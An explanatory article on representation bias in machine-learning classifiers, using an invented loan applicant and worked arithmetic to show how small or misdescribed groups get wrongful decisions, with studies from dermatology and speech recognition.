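# Representation bias in machine learning classifiers and wrongful decisions about individuals

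## What a classifier is and what representation bias means

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a person or an item to a class, such as a loan applicant to "will repay" or "will not repay", or a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". The classifiers discussed here learn to do this from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use them to help make decisions about individuals, and their mistakes often affect some groups more than others. One cause is representation bias, a mismatch between what a classifier has learned and some of the people it classifies. It arises when the data, features or categories behind the classifier underrepresent or misrepresent parts of the population.

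### From applicant to decision

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) use a loan-approval system to explain the stages of machine learning. This section uses the same example, with an invented applicant named Nadia, who sells cooked food from a market stall and would repay the loan.

The classifier receives a list of features, each a recorded property of a person, such as income, occupation, debt history or number of credit cards. Somebody chose those features and how to clean the data. Suresh and Guttag mention some routine steps, such as filling gaps in a credit history with estimated values and merging detailed occupations into broad ones. Nadia has never held a credit card, so part of her credit history is now an estimate derived from other people's, and her stall is recorded only as "self-employed, other".

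The classifier computes a score from these features, using a formula produced by training. The lender gathers records of past borrowers, each with a label, which is the answer the classifier should learn to reproduce (here, whether that person repaid). Training then gradually adjusts the numbers in the formula until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible on average across all the examples. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, the lender has 1,000 records. It trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions of the classifier, and holds back 300 as test data. Developers leave the test data alone until the end because a classifier can do very well on its training examples by memorising them, which doesn't help it score new people.

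Suppose Nadia's score is 0.58. To reach a decision, the lender must also pick a threshold, the score above which it approves a loan. If the threshold is 0.60, the system recommends refusing her loan. A loan officer can overrule that recommendation, but people who work with such systems may defer to the output even when they have reason to doubt it. This tendency is known as automation bias.

Since Nadia would have repaid, her refusal is a false negative. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier misses, here the good payers whom the lender turns away. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags as positive, here the non-payers who get a loan. With a threshold of 0.55, the lender would have approved Nadia, but also some more non-payers. Applicants have reason to worry about false negatives, as Suresh and Guttag point out,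 while lenders may care more about false positives. Which mistake hurts the person depends on what "positive" stands for. When police search a face database for a suspect, a positive is a match, so the mistake that hurts an innocent person is a false positive.

Scores can also mislead before anybody applies a threshold. A classifier is calibrated if, among people given a score of 70%, about 70% turn out positive. Among 1,000 loan applicants with that score, 900 might be salaried and 100 might be market traders. If 612 of the salaried applicants and 88 of the traders repay, the total is 700 and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But 88% of the traders repaid, so the score understated their repayment rate by 18 percentage points.

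Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, hides poor performance on a small group in the same way. If traders make up 5% of the 300 test records, or 15 people, and the classifier is right about only 9 of them but 271 of the other 285, its overall accuracy is still 93%. The *Tutorial* (2019) on safe and reliable machine learning lists very poor performance on an underrepresented subgroup, alongside a high average, among the common sources of failure. Fifteen people are also too few to measure the traders' error rate well, because one more mistake would move it by almost seven points.

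### Representation bias

Suresh and Guttag list representation bias as one of seven sources of harm in machine learning. They say it occurs when the development sample (the people whose records the developers work with) under-represents some part of the population, and the classifier then fails to generalise well to a subset of the people it is used on.

This can happen because the developers had the wrong population in mind. Data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years earlier. It can also happen because the collection method reaches only some people. Records of an infectious disease may cover only patients judged ill enough to screen, and data gathered through a smartphone app tends to miss the old and the poor. The lender in the example has a version of this problem, since it can only know whether people repaid if somebody once lent them money.

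Less obviously, representation bias can also arise without any mistake in the sampling. Suppose a medical dataset is meant to cover adults between 18 and 40, and 5% of them are pregnant. A perfectly proportional sample will contain 5% pregnant people, but the model will still probably be less reliable for them because it has less data about them to learn from. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, uses this example to distinguish representation bias from selection bias. Selection bias, in the traditional statistical sense, means that the distribution of people in the training data differs from the true distribution. Representation bias can remain even when the sample is proportional and there is no selection bias.

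With 600 training records and a 5% minority, the classifier has 30 people from the minority and 570 from everybody else. If the true repayment rate is 80% in both groups, the standard error of the estimated rate (the typical size of the chance deviation) is about 1.7 percentage points for the 570 people and about 7.3 for the 30. The classifier also has to learn how repayment varies with income, debt and occupation, and once it divides the 30 people by those features, there may be only two or three who resemble Nadia.

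Selection bias can also reduce representation bias. If a lender deliberately collected extra records of traders until they made up a third of the data, it would introduce selection bias, because the sample would no longer match the population, but it would quite possibly reduce representation bias. A group's percentage of the data is not enough to judge whether it is well represented, because 5% of 600 records is 30 people, while 5% of ten million is half a million, which is plenty for many purposes. Even a large group can still be a problem if it is a small share of the data, since it carries little weight in an average over everybody.

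Suresh and Guttag's real example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45% of the images came from the United States, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2.1%. Shankar and colleagues found in 2017 that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as India or Pakistan. ImageNet's sample was plainly out of proportion to the world, so it had both selection bias and representation bias.

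The University of Illinois course text *Algorithmic Bias* states more bluntly that machine learning tends to penalise anything uncommon in its training data. This is a good rule of thumb but a little too strong. Rarity makes a score unreliable, but the error can be in the person's favour. For example, a small group whose members default more often than average may well gain from a classifier that treats them like everybody else.

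Suresh and Guttag's definition concerns who is in the data. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, includes misrepresentation and "hyperrepresentation" of a group as well as underrepresentation. The broader sense is more useful for tracing a wrong decision to its cause, because a group can be numerous in the data and still be badly described. Even if traders made up half of the lender's records, a form designed around monthly salaries would still fit them poorly.

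The dominant group is the one that largely determines what the classifier learns, through its examples or its way of labelling and describing people, so it need not be the largest group in the population. Women are about half of humanity, but surveys of the people who write Wikipedia, a common source of training text, put the share of women and girls at between 8.8% and 15%. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, takes these figures from Bender and colleagues.

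Representation bias is different from representational harm. Barocas and colleagues, whose terms Suresh and Guttag adopt, divide the harms of automated systems into allocative harms, where a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, and representational harms, where it stigmatises or stereotypes people. A search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records next to African American names causes representational harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan. Representation bias can cause representational harm, but each can occur without the other. Nadia's refusal is an allocative harm and involves no demeaning picture of anyone. Conversely, a system can learn a demeaning stereotype from text that mentions a group constantly.

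### Ignorance and error

Suresh and Guttag open with two imagined cases that look alike at first. A medical researcher trains a classifier to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and the results for women improve. A colleague trains a hiring classifier on résumés and the ratings that human assessors gave the candidates, and finds that it seldom recommends women. He also adds more women to the data, but the results don't change. Adding records helped the heart-attack classifier because it had lacked examples. The hiring classifier already had plenty, but the ratings were skewed against women in both the original and the added records.

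An ignorance-based failure is a wrong result caused by the classifier's lack of the examples, features or categories needed to judge the person. An error-based failure is one caused by a false association the classifier has learned about similar people. These are working labels, not established machine learning terms. Nadia's refusal could be either kind of failure, for several different reasons.

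If the training data contained only four market traders, Nadia's score is little better than a guess, and more records of traders would improve it. If the data contained thousands of traders, the problem may instead be that the form asks only about bank loans and credit cards. Nadia has paid her rent on time for ten years and has never missed a payment to her neighbourhood savings club, but the form has no place for either fact, so her record looks the same as that of a trader who pays nobody. A question about rent or savings could distinguish them, but more records with the same information could not. The *Tutorial* similarly distinguishes "inadequate" data, in which a subgroup is too scarce, from "bad" data, which lack the information that the task requires.

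The categories themselves can also leave out information about a person. Suppose the form offers "employee", "unemployed" and "retired", and Nadia ticks "unemployed" although it doesn't fit her situation. Even if every later step works as designed, the result will not describe her. *Equity Bias* (2026) raises a similar concern, that systems lack the concepts needed to interpret the experience of marginalised people.

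A classifier with ample data on traders can still learn something untrue about them if the labels are wrong. If the lender's clerks recorded traders' late payments as defaults, but not those of salaried customers, the classifier will learn that traders default. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of problem measurement bias. In their notation, a sampling function, s, selects the people, and another function, t, turns what happened to them into recorded labels. Collecting data on more people changes s but does not correct t, so the new labels will be wrong in the same way.

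A feature can be accurate and still mean something different for this group. Among salaried borrowers, irregular deposits may be a sign of a lost job. Nadia's result from a rainy week followed by a festival. A classifier that has learned one meaning for everybody will treat her ordinary trade as a sign of financial distress. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. Their example comes from Patton and colleagues, who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Phrases that might convey aggression elsewhere were sometimes lyrics by a local rapper, which annotators from the community could recognise but general-purpose language tools could not.

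Or the classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that was correlated with the outcome in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. Suppose one branch still took paper applications, and a flood ruined many of its customers in the year the data covers. Paper forms would then be correlated with default in the data. If Nadia fills in a paper form, the classifier may count that against her, even though she is applying in another town in a dry year.

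Several writers have made similar distinctions. Miragoli distinguishes the "deficiency" of machine-learning systems, their limited ability to interpret whatever is statistically rare, from their "toxicity", the biased and harmful content they take over from dominant groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) cites the philosopher José Medina's distinction between groups that are unseen or illegible and groups that are visible but misunderstood. Miragoli's distinction is probably the nearest precedent, but the match is not exact because toxicity implies prejudice somewhere in the source material, and a flood at one branch involves no prejudice.

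In practice the two kinds of failure overlap. If three of the four traders in the data happened to default, a classifier may learn that traders are bad risks, and a shortage of examples has then produced a false generalization about a group. Miragoli likewise treats deficiency and toxicity as distinct but most damaging in combination, because a system with few resources for interpreting an unusual case falls back on the majority's categories, including the prejudiced ones. Nadia receives the same refusal in each of these cases, so nobody can tell from the letter alone whether the lender needs more records, a better form or different labels.

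## How a classifier comes to fit the largest group

Ordinary training fits a classifier to the labels only on average across the examples, most of which come from the largest group. That alone can produce a rule that suits the largest group and misjudges other people, even when the features are accurate, the labels are correct, and the training contains no instruction to favour any group.

### The average loss

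The loss on an example is a number for how far the classifier's output is from the label. It might be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between score and label. Call the classifier f and its average loss over everybody R(f). If group g makes up a share π_g of the population and has an average loss of R_g(f), then

R(f) = Σ π_g R_g(f)

where Σ means a sum over the groups. This is only arithmetic, since an overall average is always the average of the group averages, weighted by size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show that the same weights apply to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the formula at each step.

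In a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, one percentage point of error in A adds as much to the average error as nine points in B. A change that lowers error by two points in A and raises it by ten in B therefore lowers the average, so it counts as an improvement. If B is only 1% of the population, one point in A counts as much as 99 points in B.

The group a classifier misjudges can be much smaller than the demographic group it belongs to. Wang and colleagues studied automated scoring of a California school science test, where students still learning English are a minority. Only 3.76% of these students' answers were high-scoring, and those made up less than 1% of all answers. The classifier therefore learns what a good answer looks like mostly from other students, and it tends to give too low a score to an English learner who knows the science but writes differently.

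### One rule for two groups

Suppose group A is 900 salaried loan applicants, group B is 100 market traders like Nadia, and the lender sorts everyone into three score bands. The table shows how many people in each band would repay.

| Score band | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 300 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 33 of 330 (10%) |
| Middle | 90 of 300 (30%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 122 of 340 (36%) |
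| High | 270 of 300 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 297 of 330 (90%) |

A low or high score indicates the same repayment rate in both groups. In the middle band, 30% of salaried applicants (group A) repay, compared with 80% of traders (group B), but the lender sees only the pooled rate of 36%. With squared loss, the best single probability c for this band satisfies Σ π_g (c − p_g) = 0, where p_g is a group's repayment rate in the band and π_g is its share of the band. So c = Σ π_g p_g = (300/340) × 30% + (40/340) × 80% ≈ 36%. This is 6 percentage points above the true rate for A and 44 points below that for B.

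To make as few mistakes as possible, the lender accepts a band only if more than half of its members repay, so it refuses the middle band. It then decides wrongly on 150 of the 900 salaried applicants (16.7%) and 38 of the 100 traders (38%). It refuses 31% of the creditworthy salaried applicants and 56% of the creditworthy traders. Traders repay more often than salaried applicants (62% against 43%), yet the lender accepts a slightly smaller share of them (30% against 33%).

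The training has not malfunctioned here. The overall error rate is 18.8%, and accepting the middle band would raise it to 28.4%.

Now suppose the lender collects records of 900 traders, in the same proportions as before. In the middle band, 378 of 660 people repay, or 57%, so the pooled rule accepts that band. Balancing the data this way lowers the error rate for traders to 14% but raises it for salaried applicants to 30%, because the lender now gives loans to 210 salaried applicants in the middle band of A who won't repay. Counting each of the original traders nine times would have the same effect.

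The change is also abrupt. The decision for the middle band switches from refusal to acceptance at 500 traders, so a lender that increased the number of traders in its data from 100 to 400 would still make the same decisions.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a lemma about the classifier with the lowest average loss in a fixed set. Any other classifier in the set must do worse for at least one group, unless the two have the same loss as each other in every group. If the other classifier did better for some groups and no worse for the rest, its weighted average loss would be lower, so the first could not have had the lowest average. The lemma applies to classifiers that have reached the minimum average loss for the population. A classifier trained on a small sample usually hasn't, so in practice more data can sometimes help every group.

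The lender can avoid this problem by considering a larger set of possible rules. If it refuses the middle band in A and accepts it in B, the error rates are 16.7% and 14%, the lowest possible for each group with these three bands. Creditworthy salaried applicants would still have a grievance, since the lender would refuse 31% of them and only 5% of creditworthy traders. A feature that explains the difference between the groups would be better. Perhaps salaried people get middle scores because they missed payments, and traders because they have no payslips. If the form recorded the reason, one rule could treat the two cases differently without using group membership.

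*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) expresses how much of the gap between groups comes from pooling by dividing the gap under one shared model by the gap that remains when each group has its own model. For error rates in the loan example, this ratio is 21.3 to 2.7, or about 8, with 100 traders, and still 6 with 900. The paper itself analyzes ridge regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum of the features, and also finds that a shared model can widen the gap even between groups of equal size.

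### Simple models and short training

The lender's software might learn the exception for traders if occupation is among the features. But many exceptions in a sample are due to chance, so developers discourage classifiers from learning exceptions. They do this with regularisation, which is any penalty or limit that keeps the learned formula simple.

A penalty on special rules hurts small groups more. Suppose that training can add a rule for traders with middle scores, at a penalty equal to three percentage points of average loss. Accepting those traders reduces mistakes from 32 to 8 per 1,000 applicants, which lowers average loss by 2.4 points. That is less than the penalty, so training leaves the rule out. If traders made up 20% of applicants instead of 10%, the same rule would lower average loss by 4.8 points and training would include it.

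Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, found this kind of effect in a well-known set of US census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. They trained one classifier made of five small decision trees and another made of fifty, and the two were almost equally accurate, at 85% and 86%. But 11% of the women in the data earned more than $50,000, and the simpler classifier predicted that only 6% did. The larger classifier also predicted too few, though it came closer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer the larger one.

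Making the classifier more complex isn't a general solution. On records of criminal defendants, Cunningham and Delany found that a decision tree with 30 end points was more accurate on new cases than one with over 1,300. But the smaller tree also underestimated reoffending more, particularly among white defendants, who reoffended less often than average in the data and benefited from the error.

O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, suggest a further reason for underprediction in small groups. If K out of N similar people repaid, and every repayment rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the true rate is (K + 1)/(N + 2), not K/N. When everyone repaid, the smaller group therefore gets the lower estimate, 83% for 4 out of 4 compared with 94% for 16 out of 16. When no one repaid, the smaller group gets the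 higher estimate, 17% for 0 out of 4 compared with 6% for 0 out of 16.

Across more than 70 subsets of two datasets, a measure built on this idea correlated with underprediction by an ordinary decision tree, at 0.56 in one dataset and 0.85 in the other. This gives the idea some support, but many classifiers don't use such a formula. A plain decision tree normally outputs the raw proportion, so the correlation may partly reflect other difficulties with small groups.

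Limited capacity is a different obstacle, because more data doesn't remove it. Suppose a classifier can only learn that risk steadily rises or steadily falls with debt. Traders with moderate debts might be the safest, since those with none cannot afford stock and those with a lot are in trouble. No straight line fits that pattern, even with a million traders in the data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that if none of the available formulas can describe a group accurately, some error in that group will remain even when the data are abundant, balanced and free of noise.

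Even a classifier with enough capacity may need a long time to learn about the minority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) compare a classifier trained on everyone with one trained on the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the parameters of the two are at most 4τ/δ apart. τ is an upper limit on both the size of the minority's gradient and how fast that gradient changes, and δ is a lower limit on how sharply the majority's loss curves near the majority-only solution. A small minority makes τ small, so the two solutions are nearly the same.

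They then ran an image-classification experiment in which the minority supplied about 3% of the examples. They trained a network on the majority examples until it settled, then continued training on all the data. Moving from the first solution to the second changed the parameters by only 0.6% but took an average of 469 further passes through the data. A few hundred passes is a normal length for an entire training run. A developer who stops when the average loss flattens may therefore have a classifier that has learned very little from the minority examples.

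### Experiments that change the mix

The arithmetic shows how a small share of the training data can hurt a group, but not how often this happens in practice. The most direct test is to vary the group's share and keep the test data fixed.

For *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues built seven kinds of training set from an archive of 35,884 usable images of benign and malignant skin lesions. The share of images from women was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. They kept the number of malignant lesions, the ratio of malignant to benign lesions, and the ratio of patients above 60 to those below the same throughout. They repeated the procedure five times and always tested on equal numbers of men and women. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score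 than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

The standard classifier did clearly better on men when all or 95% of the training images came from men. When all the images came from women, it did better on women, though by a smaller margin, and with 95% women it did about equally well on both sexes. Each training set had roughly 3,500 images, so about 175 images of men were enough to close the gap, while the same number of images of women was not. The researchers suspect that the network relies on cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this.

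For age, however, the classifier did best on patients aged 50 or under whether the training data skewed younger, skewed older or had equal numbers in each age bracket. Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes that can hide a lesion, and adding older patients to the training data doesn't make their lesions easier to see.

The sex result probably depends on the size of the dataset. Raumanns and colleagues contrast it with a study by Sies and colleagues, which found no statistically significant difference between the sexes in a commercial skin-cancer classifier. The classifier's developers had used more than 150,000 images, mostly from men, but even a 5 per cent share for women would be more than 7,500 images. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the pattern was weaker on two outside collections of images, so the exact shape of their curve is less certain than the broad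 finding that a classifier performs worse on women when its training images are heavily skewed towards men.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about representation in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They took seven datasets commonly used in fairness research and removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, leaving the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they kept everyone but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They averaged each result over ten runs.

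The table gives the gap in false negative rates between the disadvantaged and advantaged groups, in percentage points. "Positive" is the desirable outcome, such as good credit or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The last column gives the AUC of a second classifier that predicts a person's group from the other features.

| Task and disadvantaged group | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for guessing the group |
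|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, African-American | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Low-crime community, non-white | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Good credit, aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest disease, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
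| Skin tumour, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the group entirely made the gap significantly larger in only two of the eight rows, those for women's incomes and women's chest X-rays. In the income data, the gap for women was still only 9 points after the researchers had removed 80% of the women. The size of the dataset helps explain this, since some 2,500 women would have remained in the training data. The credit and crime rows are weaker evidence because their results varied by 7 to 14 points from run to run, enough to hide a moderate effect.

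A stable gap can still be large. Unmarried people faced a gap of 36 points with their full share of the data, so underrepresentation cannot have been the main cause. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

Label bias, where labels are systematically wrong for one group, did far more damage. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels for women in the income data widened the gap as much as removing every woman. The researchers also combined the two problems and report that, with a fifth of the labels flipped, a group can be better off absent from the training data. The averages support this in six of the eight rows, but in most of them the difference is smaller than its standard deviation. The result is clearest for unmarried people.

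False labels did the most harm where other features, which Ceccon and colleagues call proxies, revealed who belonged to the group. A classifier can only learn that women have low incomes if something in the record distinguishes women from men. In the employment data, the features reveal little about ethnicity, so the false labels lowered the scores of both groups and the gap hardly grew. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter version of the study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, reports that false labels had less and less influence on the gap in the income data as the researchers removed the most revealing features one by one, from 13 features down to 5.

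### When numbers matter

These results are consistent with each other if a group's share of the training data matters mainly where its members need a different rule. When income, debt and job history predict repayment in the same way for everyone, a classifier can learn the rule from one group and apply it to another that was absent from the training data. Where the groups differ, as in the middle band of the loan example, their shares of the data determine which group's rule the classifier follows.

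Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took partly trained classifiers and continued training them on 11 different mixtures of two groups. One group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, while the total number of examples stayed fixed. For chest X-rays, the share of older patients made no difference to accuracy on older patients. For skin images, leaving out one of the source collections lowered accuracy on images from that collection by almost 10%. The usual explanations, that a group was scarce in the earlier training data or that the classifier had started out worse on it, failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share.

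The difference between the classifier's internal representations of the two groups was a better predictor. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it makes a decision. The researchers compared the two groups' lists for people with the same label. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two groups' chances of falling in any one region of the space of possible lists. They prove that if this distance is at most ε and only the final decision step changes, a new mixture of the groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

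In one test, classifiers had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and the digits were red or green. A classifier trained only on red digits did about as well on green ones, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is even. One trained on few digits under 5 did badly on them, because learning that 7 is odd doesn't help a classifier identify 2 as even.

The loan example also qualifies under this measure, using the score bands instead of the network's internal numbers. Among people who repay, 52% of the traders are in the middle band, compared with 23% of the salaried applicants, a distance of 29 points. English learners' science answers probably qualify too. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish them from other students' answers with an AUC of about 0.8, even among answers with the same score.

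If a developer can afford to collect only some kinds of extra data, the most useful groups to balance may not be the obvious ones. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points. But some of their comparisons used categories as coarse as "white" and "non-white", so finding little effect doesn't rule out that a smaller ethnic group needs more examples.

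## Failures from ignorance: missing examples, features and categories

A lender can know too little about Nadia because it has seen too few market traders, because its form leaves out whatever separates good traders from bad ones, or because it has no category that describes her.

### Too few examples

When a classifier has few examples of a group, it can trust them or fall back on what it has learned about everybody else. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, build this choice into an image-recognition system with a formula that works equally well for loans. An average taken from n examples of a group receives the weight

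α = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

and the average for everybody receives the rest, 1 − α. Here σ² is the variance between individuals in a group and τ² is the variance between groups.

Suppose 80% of the traders in the data repaid, compared with 60% of all borrowers, and groups' repayment rates typically differ from the average by about ten percentage points. Then σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and τ² is 0.1² = 0.01. With four traders, α is only 0.2 and the estimate for traders is 64%. With 16 traders it is 70%, and with 400 it is 79%. Most classifiers don't use this formula, but regularisation has a similar effect. So when examples of a group are missing, its scores typically lie too close to the overall average.

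If a classifier bases its score for traders on only four examples, the score depends heavily on which four were sampled. If many lenders each sampled four traders from a population in which 80% repay, about 41% of the lenders would see all four repay, 41% would see three repay, and 18% would see two or fewer. With 400 traders each, nearly all the lenders would see a repayment rate between 76% and 84%. So with only four traders, a trader's score may change a great deal when the developer retrains the classifier on a fresh sample. Pulling the estimate towards the average for all borrowers makes it steadier, but it also means treating traders more like everybody else.

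### Skin cancer on darker skin

Many of the best-known examples come from dermatology. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five standard image classifiers on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. The collection doesn't record skin tone, but the researchers estimate that about 5% of it shows darker skin. They consider this roughly proportional to skin cancer rates, which are much lower in people with darker skin (0.9 melanomas per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in people with lighter skin).

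They then tested the classifiers on the BOSQUE test set, 165 images from Bogotá. Of these, 107 showed lighter skin and 58 darker skin, according to the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. Despite proportional sampling, all five classifiers were less accurate on darker skin. The most accurate, ResNet-50, correctly classified 84% of the lesions on lighter skin and 66% of those on darker skin.

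The widest gap was in precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that really were malignant. For ResNet-50 it was 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin. The paper's introduction treats this as a sign that the classifiers mistake cancers for harmless lesions in darker-skinned patients. But low precision means false alarms, and missed cancers show up in a different figure. The published rates are enough to reconstruct the counts for ResNet-50:

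| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 79 | 19 |
| Malignant lesions missed | 9 (11%) | 4 (21%) |
| Benign lesions | 28 | 39 |
| Benign lesions wrongly flagged | 8 (29%) | 16 (41%) |
| Flagged lesions that were malignant | 70 of 78 (90%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

In the test set, about 74% of the lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with only 33% of those on darker skin. When most lesions are malignant, even a mediocre classifier will be right about most of the lesions it flags. If ResNet-50 had had the same error rates on darker skin as on lighter skin, its precision on darker skin would still have been only about 60%. The mix of lesions therefore explains roughly 30 points of the 41-point gap in precision.

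The rest of the gap reflects higher error rates on darker skin, as one would expect from a shortage of examples. But four missed cancers out of 19 is very weak evidence, and for ResNet-50 the differences in missed cancers and false alarms are not statistically significant. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of lesions, was 0.88 on lighter skin and 0.78 on darker skin, and none of the five classifiers had a significant gap in AUC.

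Morales-Forero and colleagues are right that a proportional sample does not guarantee accuracy for a small group. Their test is weaker evidence that scarcity caused the worse results, because five per cent of HAM10000 is about 500 images, and in the experiment by Raumanns and colleagues about 175 images of men were enough to close the gap between the sexes. HAM10000 also omits some kinds of lesion that are common on darker skin, and adding more images of the kinds it already has would not fix that.

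Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of disease by using 656 images in which the diagnoses are broadly similar across three skin-tone groups. For each of four models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst groups. A model trained on skin cancers did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose image model did worst on the darkest.

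This doesn't show that skin tone is harmless, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. At that size, three equally good results would typically differ by roughly 0.1 through chance alone. The test could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage for darker skin, or shown one that wasn't there.

Other studies do find a disadvantage. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) evaluated SkinGPT-4, a model that takes a picture of a skin condition and answers in text. Dermatologists assessed its output on 300 cases using measures including diagnostic accuracy and usefulness, and the results for the lightest and darkest skin differed by 0.10 to 0.15 across the measures. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) looked at individual skin colours instead of broad types.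 Accuracy mostly rose with the number of training examples close to a person's colour. People with an unusual tone could therefore get worse results even within the majority skin type, and an average for the whole type would hide this.

### Speech recognition

Speech is a better test of the effect of missing examples than skin, because researchers can compare people who say the same words. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the recording.

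The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaces, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person spoke. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is useless, so were the transcripts of 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had probably learned from too little audio of Black speakers. The systems' vocabularies covered between 98% and 99% of the words both groups said, so vocabulary did not explain the higher error rates for Black speakers. Grammar did not seem to explain them either, because publicly available language models, which predict the next word from the previous ones, predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better overall. On 206 matched phrases of five to eight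 identical words, the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, which pointed to pronunciation and rhythm.

They could not check the companies' training data, but a later experiment supports the conclusion. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that training a recogniser further on automatically selected recordings of African American English reduced the relative disparity between that dialect and mainstream American English by 38.9%.

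Another weakness of the 2020 study was that the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region may have contributed to the difference. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing four commercial systems in 2022 with 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, who read from a word list. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had only four speakers, and one of the four systems did equally well on white and African American speakers.

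Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but Black speakers still get the worst results. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, 2026) compared nine openly available systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. In all nine systems, Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made errors on 8.45% of Black speakers' words and 2.79% of white speakers' words. Both rates are low compared with those from 2020, though read speech is easier to transcribe than interviews. The error rate for Black speakers was about three times the rate for white speakers, compared with twice in the study by Koenecke and colleagues.

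A larger ratio between two groups' error rates isn't necessarily worse for the people concerned. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had almost the same error rate for both groups (10.2% and 9.4%, not a significant difference), but a Black speaker would still get slightly better results from Qwen. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium version, then rose to 19.0% in the large version. About half of the large version's errors were words the speaker hadn't said.

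Many of these insertions were either phrases repeated in a loop or small grammatical words. Others changed the meaning, as when one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and the transcript read "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". When the sound gave the system too little information, it produced a more common sentence, much as the loan score falls back towards the average.

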